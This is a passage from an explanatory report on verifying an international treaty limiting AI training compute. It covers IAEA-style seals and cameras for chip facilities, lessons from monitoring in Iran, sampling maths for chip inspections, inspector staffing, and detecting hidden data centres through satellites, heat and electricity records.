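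Most existing chips were not built to require a permit. Nvidia might be able to add the requirement through new firmware, but owners could refuse the update, and someone who had smuggled H100s into China would. Unless the old firmware can already block chips that lack a permit, nobody could remotely enforce the requirement on chips whose owners refused. The requirement would work best on chips that Nvidia has yet to make. Enforcing it on installed chips would take their owners' cooperation or physical access to the servers.

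## Holding chips in monitored facilities

A remote test doesn't work on a chip that is switched off, packed in a crate or too old to have a secret key. An authority can keep track of such chips by storing them where any removal would leave a trace. Nuclear inspectors do this with uranium and reactor fuel, a method they call containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, locks and seals that show whether someone has opened a door or a container. Surveillance means cameras and other sensors. Together they give inspectors continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that an item they counted is still the same item in the same place, so they don't have to count everything again at each visit.

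### How nuclear inspectors keep watch between visits

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. That is little more than two per site, so equipment has to do much of the monitoring. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals and nearly 3,000 verifications in the field. Scher and colleagues quote an IAEA description that also lists about 400 radiation detectors and other sensors.

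A seal is meant to reveal tampering. Anyone with cutters can remove one, but it should be very hard to put back without leaving a sign. The IAEA relies mainly on three types of seal.

| Seal | How it works | How inspectors check it | Possible use with chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | The ends of a wire loop sit inside a capsule with random scratches on its inner surface | They cut it off and compare the scratches with an earlier photograph | Pallets that will stay in storage for months |
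| Fibre-optic | Closing it cuts some strands of a cable at random, which leaves a pattern of bright and dark dots | They photograph the dots on the spot | Server lids and storage cages |
| Electronic | Pulses of light run through a fibre loop, and a memory logs every interruption | They read the log, sometimes remotely | Doors that staff have to open |

The agency's cameras sit in housings that show any attempt to open them. They sign and encrypt their pictures, so nobody can pass off an old image as a new one, and a battery keeps them running through a power cut. One picture every few minutes is enough at a reactor's fuel pond, because moving a heavy flask of used fuel takes hours. Some equipment also sends its data to the agency over an encrypted link, so inspectors learn within hours that a camera has failed, when they might otherwise find out months later.

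At some plants, radiation detectors near the exits register any fuel that passes. Arms control treaties have allowed cruder checks. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to hold a relevant missile as it left a designated factory.

Inspectors also compare each building with the plans the state has submitted, looking for pipes or doors missing from the drawings. Under the original rule, states had to submit those plans about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a stricter version requires them as soon as a government decides to build. Iran stopped applying the stricter version in 2021. In June 2025 it announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned their first visit for the next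 day, 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that morning, and a year later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

### Halls, cages and loading bays

Sealing every rack in a working data centre would be impractical. The 86 large sites in Epoch AI's database average about 100,000 H100-equivalents each. If these were all H100s, with four eight-chip servers to a rack, an average site would have about 3,100 racks. Sealing the racks at all 86 sites would take about 270,000 seals, eleven times as many as the IAEA verified in 2025. Technicians would also have to break seals regularly to replace failed parts. At the failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 100,000 chips would replace more than one chip a day, and cables, fans and power supplies fail as well.

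It would be easier to treat the whole hall as the container and control what passes through its doors. Scher and Thiergart propose joint monitoring of the entrances used to move equipment, and rate it as highly feasible within two years. They think existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Inside, they expect international inspectors to install their own cameras and aim them at the chips to see whether anyone removes, adds or modifies one. The inspectors should probably own the exit cameras too, since a host that controls a camera could replace its live feed with old footage.

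Cameras at a chip facility would have to be timed differently from those at a fuel pond. A technician can carry a chip through a door in seconds, so a camera on a loading bay has to record continuously or start when something moves.

Seals would still suit rooms people seldom enter. Spare chips could stay in a locked cage with an electronic seal that logs each opening. When a chip fails, a technician could take it to a bench in a room with cameras, scan its number and its replacement's, and drop the dead chip into a sealed bin. Under MIRI's draft, a dead chip still counts as a working one, so the bin needs the same protection as the spares. A site with 100,000 chips would collect about 110 dead ones between quarterly visits.

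Vehicles are harder to check than they were under the missile treaty, because an H100 on a plug-in card weighs only about 1.2 kilograms. Ten of them could easily go undetected on a truck scale that reads in steps of 20 kilograms, though a complete server, at about 130 kilograms, should show up. Opening every outgoing vehicle would work better than weighing it, and is feasible at a data centre because little leaves the site except waste, packaging and old equipment.

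In the design check, inspectors would look for a second loading door or an electricity supply that is not on the plans. They could also measure the building. If the outside wall is 100 metres long and the declared halls, corridors and walls add up to 92 metres, they should ask what fills the other eight. As with nuclear plants, the best time to file plans is before construction begins. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA publishes guidelines for designing plants that are easy to inspect. A similar guide for data centres might recommend one loading bay and a spare-parts store with a single door.

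### Moving 500 chips

Consider a film-effects studio that owns 500 H100s: 62 servers with eight chips each, and four spares in a box. Under Article V of MIRI's draft, the chips would have to be in a monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. At Epoch's average price they are worth about $12.5 million, so ordinary thieves are a risk as well as smugglers. The move could go like this:

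| Time | Step | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days before | The studio gives notice, and the technical body checks the 500 numbers against the register | Approval, route and name of the carrier |
| The day before | Inspectors have each chip sign a random number, with the spares taking turns in a test server. Technicians shut everything down, and inspectors seal the 62 servers and the box | 500 chip numbers matched to 63 seals |
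| 8 a.m. | The carrier loads the truck, and an inspector puts an electronic seal on its doors | Handover signed by studio, driver and inspector |
| 2 p.m. | The receiving site reads the log of the door seal and checks the 63 inner seals | Handover signed by driver, site and inspector |
| Next five days | Technicians install the servers, and the 496 chips in them sign again. The spares go into a sealed cage | New location for each chip |
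| Day six | An inspector visits the studio's old server room | Photographs of the empty racks |

The two layers of seals save inspectors a lot of retesting if something goes wrong. If the log shows that someone opened the truck for twelve minutes at a motorway stop, but all 63 inner seals are intact, the inspectors still know where every chip is. If the seal on one server is missing, they retest only its eight chips. If only the truck doors were sealed, they would have to retest all 500.

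The visit to the old server room would expose any chips the studio had never declared. The handover records show who is responsible if something goes missing. If the truck arrives with 62 seals instead of 63, the carrier has to explain the missing one, because the driver signed for 63 that morning.

Article V covers only part of this procedure: the notice, the approval, the inspectors' right to watch and the custody records. For shipments abroad, the two countries must also agree on the route and on who holds and receives the chips. A customs officer who opened a crate at the border would break the seals, so the inspectors would have to be there or give customs staff replacement seals and a form to record them on.

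### Keeping stored chips switched off

Some chips might go into storage. Under Article VII of MIRI's draft, operators would have to switch off any chips that the technical body can't verify are doing only permitted work. Inspectors or an approved device would then have to confirm continually that the chips stayed off.

Power readings are good evidence of this, because AI chips use a lot of electricity. The studio's 62 servers would draw about 620 kilowatts at full load, while the lights and heating in a warehouse might take 20. On the draft's assumptions, 500 H100s would need about 23 days to reach its limit for a training run, but a meter on the warehouse's supply would show the extra load from the first hour. The servers would also give off enough heat for a cheap temperature sensor to detect.

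A single server running in secret would be harder to notice, since it would add only 10 kilowatts. But its eight chips would need four years to reach the limit.

A generator would bypass the meter, so inspectors need other evidence too. They could disconnect the power and network cables, store the cables in a different building and seal the servers inside a cage with a camera on its door. If the chips have to stay in their original racks, inspectors can switch off the circuit breaker, seal it and photograph the loose ends of the cables. This is weaker because a technician could reconnect a rack within hours, though a remote alarm on the meter would help.

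Seals are especially useful for stored chips. A running chip with a secret key can prove its identity every hour, but a switched-off chip can't, and a few may no longer start after two years in storage. An intact seal would show that a dead chip is the one that went into the cage.

### When a seal breaks or a camera fails

Continuity of knowledge is easy to lose by accident. A forklift may tear off a seal, or a camera's storage may fill up. Inspectors therefore often use two measures that are unlikely to fail together. If the camera in a storage room stops for nine hours but the electronic seal on the only door shows no opening, continuity is preserved. If both fail, inspectors don't know what happened in those nine hours and have to count the chips again.

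Inspectors recount the chips to re-establish what the inventory contains. They compare the numbers on the chips with the register and have the newer chips sign a random number. A100s have no key to sign with, so they need a closer physical examination. Once the inspectors have matched the chips to the register, they put on new seals and the record starts again from that day.

A recount after a gap in monitoring can't show how the chips were used during it. Uranium enriched further during the gap would measure differently afterwards, but a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as before it. The length of gap that inspectors can tolerate therefore depends on how many chips are in the room. Five hundred stored H100s would need 23 days to reach the limit, so reading the meter and checking the seals every two weeks would leave too little time for a full run. Ten thousand would need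 about 28 hours, so an alarm would have to reach the inspectors the same day.

### Iran's missing recordings

The best-documented loss of continuity of knowledge happened in Iran. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA continuously monitored the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the deal. It agreed to leave the agency's cameras running but kept the recordings, promising to hand them over at an unspecified date, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). The arrangement expired on 24 June.

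The day before, an apparent act of sabotage had damaged a workshop at Karaj, and Iran took down the four cameras there. Inspectors did not see them until 4 September. One was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two looked intact, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were not among the remains. By late August, inspectors had gone three months without servicing equipment elsewhere in the country or replacing its storage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*.

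The two sides then agreed that inspectors could service the equipment, while the storage media would stay in Iran under both IAEA and Iranian seals, according to the IAEA (2021). Neither side could open the recordings without the other finding out. A separate agreement in December settled the dispute over access to Karaj. It left the missing data unit unexplained, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he doubted that the unit had simply vanished, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*.

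In June 2022 Iran removed all the equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, among other things, and cannot restore it. The agency no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made, so it had no total to compare a new count with.

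The uranium stayed under inspection until Israel attacked in June 2025. The agency then withdrew its inspectors, Iran suspended cooperation, and the record of the uranium stopped too. For the uranium, the agency at least has a starting figure. It estimates that Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent on the day the attacks began, of which its inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. Grossi said in June 2026 that inspectors would check on a first visit whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

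By November no such visit had taken place. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes Grossi's conclusion that the agency can't rule out diversion. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored part of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

A monitored data centre would resemble the stock of uranium. If a government expelled the inspectors for a year and then let them return, they could still check the chips against a list of serial numbers. A chip factory would resemble the centrifuge workshops, because after a year without monitoring, inspectors would not know how many new chips it had made, and a perfect count of the old ones would not help. An agreement should therefore give factories the most reliable monitoring equipment, with two independent systems at each exit.

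Cameras and seals also depend on the host's consent. Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, but the record still ended within days. Iran's cameras stored their pictures on site. Sending the pictures abroad as they were recorded would at least have saved those taken at Karaj before the explosion.

### Chips compared with uranium

A chip is easier to steal than used reactor fuel because it fits in a backpack and emits no radiation that could set off a detector at the door. A used fuel assembly from an ordinary power reactor weighs around half a tonne and is deadly to handle without shielding, so a thief would need a crane and a heavy shielded flask.

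One missing chip matters far less than one missing bomb's worth of plutonium, because a thief who wanted a useful cluster would have to succeed many times. An insider who carried out ten chips at a time would need 100 trips to take 1,000. If each trip carried a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, the chance of completing them all would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Imperfect checks on staff could therefore be good enough. This calculation assumes that the risk on each trip is independent, which would not be true if the insider had bribed the guard.

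The constant repairs are a bigger weakness. Used fuel can sit in a sealed cask for decades, whereas technicians have to go in and out of a data hall every day. In a large hall, a cheat could hide a few removals among the many door openings and replaced parts. Unlike uranium, a running chip with a key can prove its identity, which offsets much of this weakness. The operator could have each of these chips sign a random number from a server that the inspectors keep in the same building. If a chip stopped responding, the inspectors could look for it in the repair log.

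### The cost of watching

The IAEA estimated in 2025 that its extra monitoring in Iran, under the 2015 deal and a related protocol, would cost €10.4 million a year. If monitoring each of the 86 large sites in Epoch's database cost as much, the total would be about €900 million a year. A single building would probably cost far less to monitor, and even this total is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that buyers spend on AI chips every quarter.

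Staff would account for much of the cost. Guarding one post day and night takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works around 35. Two posts at each of the 86 sites would need about 860 people. For comparison, Iran had approved 122 IAEA inspectors to work in the country in 2025.

Baker roughly estimated in 2023 that the funding and disruption involved in inspecting data centres would be similar to or less than those of nuclear inspections, if the rules covered only AI development that needs a great deal of computing power. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would cover many more sites.

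The IAEA relied on voluntary contributions for €4.6 million of the €10.4 million for monitoring in Iran, and in August 2025 it had pledges to last only until the end of January 2026. MIRI's draft would instead charge each member of its governing council, initially the United States and China, a fixed share of the budget. That would make funding more secure, although either country could still withhold its payment during a dispute.

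### Inspectors in a building full of secrets

Operators would have good reason to worry about inspectors, because a data hall contains custom hardware, customers' data and files of trained models that may have cost a great deal to make. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that operators need assurance that inspectors are not a threat, but point out that operators already run some of this risk with their own staff, whom an outsider could bribe.

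Much of the worry comes from checks on what the chips are computing, but holding the chips securely requires less access. An inspector can confirm that 500 chips are still in a room by looking at their numbers and seals, without seeing a screen or a file. The host could cover custom equipment and agree on where each camera points. For larger training runs, MIRI's draft forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the building, and an operator could ask for the same rule everywhere.

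Cameras and sensors could also be used to spy on the facility. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the equipment, and that the operator physically limit what it can send. An electronic seal might need to transmit only one short message an hour saying whether it is closed, which would make it hard to use for smuggling out a model. The operator could also choose which devices to take apart. If inspectors brought 20 cameras and five contained a hidden microphone, an operator who dismantled ten at random would have only about a 1 in 60 chance of missing all five. The host could tamper with the ten cameras that were installed, so inspectors could take some of them back to a laboratory from time to time to check them.

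Baker argues that states have accepted comparable risks before. Nearly all disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He adds that engineers would first have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing users' data.

Military data centres are the hardest case. Article VII allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. At the extreme, inspectors could stay outside and check only what leaves, as they did at the missile factories. This would work reasonably well for counting chips if inspectors had first verified the stock inside. Otherwise, they would have to take the building's contents on trust.

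States also fear that inspections will help an enemy choose targets. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. In November 2026 it objected to an American reward of $20 million for information about its nuclear work, saying the reward could push IAEA staff into spying. Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

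MIRI's draft would do less to calm such fears than the IAEA can. The IAEA's inspectors work for an international body, whereas the draft gives the United States and China a direct part in verification and is meant to make it easier to disable a violator's chips. The United States and China would be exposed to each other, since each would have people in the other's data centres. Malaysia or Brazil would have to admit inspectors from both and would get no comparable view of American or Chinese sites unless the agreement gave them one. Such countries could ask to include their own inspectors in the teams that visit the two large powers, and to control who receives the floor plans of their own data centres.

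## How inspectors check a declared inventory

Seals and cameras can preserve a count only after someone has made it. Inspectors make the count, and repeat it if the record is interrupted, by comparing the declaration with the chips in the building. Baker distinguishes inspections that look for missing chips from those that look for extra ones. To find missing chips, inspectors pick entries from the declaration and ask to see those chips. To find extra chips, they pick racks and check whether the chips in them were declared. Inspectors would need to do both on most visits, because an operator who knew they only worked from the declaration could fill a spare hall with undeclared chips.

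### A visit, step by step

Suppose a site declares 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers. The inspectors give little warning, because a day would be long enough to truck chips in from another city. In nuclear inspections, states under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the IAEA's powers, admit inspectors to declared sites at two hours' notice or less, while the older rules allowed 24 hours. When the inspectors arrive, they start by freezing all movement of equipment and posting someone at each exit.

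The operator then hands over its current list. A list updated every 90 days, as in MIRI's draft, would be too old. At the failure rate cited earlier, about 110 chips would change in that time, and a random check of 300 would hit at least one outdated entry more than 25% of the time. The operator could instead log each change on the day it happens, before it knows whether inspectors are coming. The IAEA calls a similar arrangement a mailbox declaration.

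The inspectors wait until this point to draw numbers from the list. If 1,000 chips are gone, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, so an operator who saw the sample a day early would have to bring back only those three. An IAEA statistics manual covers drawing samples on site with a table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer. Rival governments would also want proof that nobody had rigged the draw. Each side could seal a secret number in an envelope, and the sum of the two numbers would decide where the draw starts.

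The operator has to produce the drawn chips within a fixed time, perhaps an hour. In Shavit's account, the inspector then compares each chip's serial number with the number drawn. The serial number is often burned into the chip and can be read both by eye and by software. A match indicates that the owner hasn't secretly resold the chip. Next, the inspector reads any activity log on the chip and looks for tampering. Most attacks on a chip's security features leave physical damage that is very hard to hide. Newer chips can also sign a random number, which would expose a copied label.

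Owners who don't want inspectors in their halls could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site, as Shavit also suggests. This can only reveal missing chips, since inspectors there can't see what else is in the hall. The journey also gives a cheating owner time to fetch a chip from somewhere else.

To look for extra chips, the inspectors count servers and read the numbers on a random selection of racks. If 1,000 undeclared chips were mixed in with the 100,000 declared ones, reading about 300 chips at random would very probably find at least one of them. A full count takes longer. Ten inspectors, each checking one server a minute, would need about three working days for this site. Baker cites an IAEA account in which a full inventory at a large nuclear facility takes up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days.

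Finally, the inspectors search the offices, storerooms and plant rooms that supposedly hold no chips. Baker suggests looking for chips by eye and with detection equipment. A thermal camera, for instance, would detect running servers but not boxed ones. The inspectors also check everything that leaves a room they haven't yet searched, because someone hiding chips could otherwise wheel a rack from room to room ahead of them.

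### How many chips to check

Inspectors rarely need to check every chip. Let N be the number of declared chips, D the number missing and P the desired chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of checks, n, is approximately:

n ≈ (1 − (1 − P)^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

The formula follows from the chance that the sample includes none of the missing chips. The sample leaves out any one missing chip with probability 1 − n/N, and all D missing chips with probability roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting that equal to 1 − P and solving for n gives the formula except for its last term, which accounts for inspectors never checking the same chip twice.

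For 100,000 declared chips, 1,000 missing and a 95 per cent chance of detection:

n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) × 99,500 ≈ 298

If only 16 chips are missing, inspectors would need to check about 17,000, or one chip in six. Sampling is therefore better at catching large thefts. Detecting the loss of 1 per cent of the stock takes about 300 checks, whether the site has 100,000 chips or a million, but detecting the loss of a handful takes close to a full count. With 300 checks, a thief who took 16 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection on that visit, but would face the same risk of being caught at every later one.

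A clean sample also leaves some doubt about the rest of the inventory. Inspectors who check plant shipments for pests have the same problem. "Sampling can never prove that a pest is truly absent", according to guidance from the North American Plant Protection Organization. It can only show, with a stated confidence, that the infestation rate is below some level.

Nuclear inspectors plan similarly. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr, explains that the IAEA bases its sample sizes on the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough are defective to supply a significant quantity of nuclear material. Inspectors also use this detection probability to judge an inspection afterwards, according to Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2022). If the team at the example site ran out of time after 240 of its 298 checks, its chance of detecting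 a theft of 1,000 chips would be about 91 per cent. That holds only if the inspectors chose the order of the checks, because an operator who chose it would leave the missing chips until last.

The formula treats all chips as equal, but a thief would take the fastest. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the same problem for nuclear items of unequal mass, assuming that the operator takes as few items as possible. A thief could steal 1,000 H100-equivalents by taking only 400 B200s, and detecting that 400 chips are missing from 100,000 takes about 745 checks.

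Inspectors need fewer checks if they sample each model separately. If the site had 40,000 B200s and 60,000 H100s, checking 297 B200s and 178 H100s would give them about a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft of 1,000 H100-equivalents. Stealing some of each model would not lower that chance.

### Sampling what chips have done

Shavit's sampling scheme is meant to detect forbidden training runs from the model snapshots described earlier. Firmware would save these snapshots at random moments, on average once every ten days in the worked example. To detect a run, inspectors would need to draw only one chip with an incriminating snapshot.

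By Shavit's figures, inspectors would have to examine about 24 per cent of all chips each year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, within 30 days of its end. For a run 400 times larger, they would have to examine only 0.06 per cent. For a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to examine about 8 per cent.

Several owners could each lend a few chips to one forbidden training run, so an audit of any single owner would probably miss it. Shavit therefore proposes that an international inspectorate treat all owners' chips as one worldwide pool and sample from that. The scheme can't work on most existing chips until somebody writes and installs the firmware it needs, but inspectors could start looking for missing chips immediately.

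### How often to return

A theft can happen the day after a visit, so the interval between visits, like a gap in the camera record, is best judged against the time the missing chips would need for a forbidden run. The table applies the times given by Scher and colleagues to the example site, assuming a 95 per cent chance of detection at each visit.

| H100s missing | Checks per visit | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Checks per year at that interval |
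|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 1.2 days | 9,100 |
| 1,000 | 298 | 12 days | 9,300 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 117 days | 9,200 |
| 16 | 17,074 | 2 years | 8,500 |

The number of chips inspectors need to sample each year hardly depends on the size of the theft. A theft one-tenth the size is ten times harder to spot, but the stolen chips take ten times as long to finish a forbidden run, so inspectors have ten times as long to notice. They could therefore check about 26 randomly chosen chips every day and have roughly a 95 per cent chance of noticing a theft of any size before the run finished. Shavit found something similar for training runs: a cheat who uses fewer chips for longer raises the chance of evasion by less than 5 per cent, because inspectors sample each chip more often in the meantime.

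The number of chips inspectors must sample depends on the limit. MIRI's draft sets a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Stolen chips would reach it in a tenth of the time, so inspectors would have to sample about 260 chips a day. In a year they would examine nearly as many chips as the site holds.

Checks could substantially reduce a site's capacity if each one interrupted its work. Baker assumed, conservatively, that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, 26 checks a day would reduce the site's capacity by about 2.6 per cent, and 260 would reduce it by about a quarter. Chips that can sign a random number can be checked while they run, so inspectors could reserve physical examinations for a small part of the sample and for older chips.

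Inspectors can realistically draw a sample every day only where they are always on site or can check the chips remotely. Elsewhere, they should visit at unpredictable times. If they came exactly every ten days, a thief would know how long the chips would go unchecked.

### Checking several sites at once

Nuclear inspectors worry about "borrowing", in which an operator fills a gap at one site with material from another. Suppose a company declares 10,000 A100s at each of two sites an hour apart but has only 19,000 in total. The inspectors count the first site on Monday. That night a truck takes 1,000 A100s, relabelled with the serial numbers of the missing chips, to the second site, and on Tuesday the count there also matches the declaration. H100s would be harder to borrow, because each one signs with its own key, which relabelling doesn't change.

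If inspectors arrived at both sites on Monday morning, the company would be 1,000 chips short. They could also freeze movements at the second site until they had finished at the first, but somebody would have to be there to enforce the freeze. Chips can cross borders overnight too, so neighbouring countries would need to coordinate their inspections.

Inspectors could group sites that lie within a day's drive of one another and hold the same older chips, then visit one group at a time without announcing which is next. Inspecting every site in a country at once would take a very large staff and is probably unnecessary.

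A cheat could also take a few chips from each of many sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, so the stolen chips might never need to be brought together. Treating all the sites as one pool deals with this too. Suppose 80 sites are each meant to hold 5,000 chips, 1,000 chips are missing in total, and inspectors check 14 at every site. If all the missing chips came from one site, the inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If 12 or 13 came from each site, the chance would still be about 94 per cent, provided that inspectors visited all 80.

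### Inspectors for 200 sites

The following estimate is for an imaginary country with 1.45 million H100s at 200 sites. Inspectors work in pairs, and each works 200 days a year. A visit to a medium or small site takes a pair two days, including travel and writing the report.

| Task | Sites | Chips per site | Frequency | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | 20 | 50,000 | Daily | 73 |
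| Medium sites | 80 | 5,000 | Every 10 days on average | 58 |
| Small sites | 100 | 500 | Every 90 days on average | 8 |
| Yearly full count at large sites | 20 | 50,000 | Once, ten inspectors for 14 days | 14 |
| Total | 200 | | | about 150 |

The visits are frequent enough for inspectors to catch a theft of 1,000 chips from a medium site, or 100 from a small one, before a forbidden run could finish. They are too far apart if a site loses all its chips at once, since a run on 5,000 H100s would reach the limit in little more than two days. To detect that loss in time, inspectors would have to rely on cameras and electricity meters between visits.

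The total leaves out managers, laboratory staff and guards. For comparison, the IAEA had about 280 active inspectors worldwide in 2021, according to Shavit. The medium and small sites alone would need about 3,300 visits a year, more than the IAEA made worldwide in 2025.

Most of the work of inspecting those sites is travel. A pair of inspectors would check only about 14 chips per visit at either size of site, so doubling the sample would add little work, but doubling the number of visits to medium sites would require another 58 inspectors.

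Shavit's method gives a similar result. In 2023 Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year, could catch a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. MIRI's limit is ten times lower, which would raise the number of inspectors to about 2,300. The imaginary country has about a twentieth of the computing power of those 10 million chips, so its share would be about 110 inspectors.

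Baker and colleagues avoid much of this expense by covering only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Under such a rule, inspectors could visit less often and skip small sites. They couldn't do that under a treaty with MIRI's threshold. If 10,000 organisations each kept 24 H100s on their own premises, visiting each once a year would take 200 inspectors. That is more than the 200 sites in the example need in total, for a sixth as many chips.

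## Finding stockpiles that nobody declared

Inspectors can check declared chips against a list, but they have no list for an undeclared stockpile. A government that wants to show it is hiding nothing has to prove that no such stockpile exists. Harack and colleagues point out that this often takes an exhaustive search, and that smaller objects are easier to hide. Satellites, aircraft and grid operators may notice the heat and electricity use of running chips, but chips stored in crates produce no such signs, so investigators have to rely on paperwork and people to find them.

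### How much power a hidden cluster needs

An H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of its server and the network need additional power. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 megawatts with this overhead, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten use a lower round figure of 1 kilowatt per chip.

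| H100s | Chips alone | At 1 kW per chip | At 1.5 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 100 MW | 150 MW |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 10 MW | 15 MW |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 1 MW | 1.5 MW |
| 100 | 70 kW | 100 kW | 150 kW |

Newer chips need less power for the same work. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts but equals 2.5 H100s, so 4,000 B200s would match 10,000 H100s while drawing 4 megawatts instead of 7. A method that detects sites above a fixed number of megawatts will therefore miss more computing power with each chip generation.

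### Satellite images and heat

Cooling equipment makes a data centre look different from other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual enough for an analyst to notice.

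A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, instead of cooling towers. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, with cooling units similar to those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

The main test of satellite detection used software that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest it missed was 3.2 megawatts, so the detection limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

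Infrared sensors can also pick up the heat from a data centre. Baker mentions that analysts can check suspected nuclear plants more simply by looking for roofs where snow doesn't build up. Heat alone doesn't identify a data centre, since bakeries and foundries are warm too. A cluster of 100 H100s gives off about as much heat as 50 household electric heaters, which would hardly stand out in a town.

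Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites and photograph a building from the side. But their pictures still show only the outside, and they need permission to enter the country's airspace.

### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night, while a data centre's use is nearly constant. An official with access to utility records could therefore search for large, flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. That is enough to run about 50,000 H100s, so a mine would be good cover for a secret AI cluster unless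 someone inspected the site.

The search gets much harder below 10 megawatts. By the same estimate, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kilowatts. A data centre of that size also draws power like a mid-sized business with refrigeration or night work, and the United States alone has millions of those.

An owner could avoid the utility's records by generating electricity on site. A diesel generator powering 1,000 H100s would burn roughly 10,000 litres a day, or about one tanker load every three days. Those deliveries would also leave a trace, though a generator fed by a gas pipeline would not need them.

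The power lines to the biggest sites are visible from space. Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as a large data centre. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would show up in satellite images. They suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre.

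### Purchases of cooling and power equipment

Baker also proposes monitoring purchases of the equipment used to build and run data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal is a precedent, since it required Iran to get approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. A chip treaty could require suppliers to report orders for large chillers, transformers and backup power systems.

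Having suppliers report cooling orders would work best for large sites that haven't been built yet. A supplier could easily report an order for 100 megawatts of cooling, but if suppliers reported every 1-megawatt chiller, investigators would have to sort through too many hospitals and hotels. Suppliers' old records might help find existing sites, unless the buyer used a front company or converted a factory that already had the equipment.

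The table below shows what each method can do with running chips if the owner has not tried to hide them. The row on purchases is an inference from the cooling equipment that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Finds the site | Usually finds it | Looks like a hotel or hospital | Looks like a container |
| Heat | Strong | Noticeable | Weak evidence | Almost none |
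| Electricity records | Stand out | Short list of suspects | Thousands of suspects | Millions of similar customers |
| Equipment purchases | Few comparable orders | Some comparable orders | Common orders | Ordinary air conditioning |
| Challenge inspection | Confirms the site | Confirms the site | Confirms it, given the address | Must search the right room |

### Where the two papers disagree

Scher and colleagues agree with Koopmanschap and Barten more than their respective conclusions suggest. Both groups think satellites can locate sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents but are unreliable for finding smaller ones.

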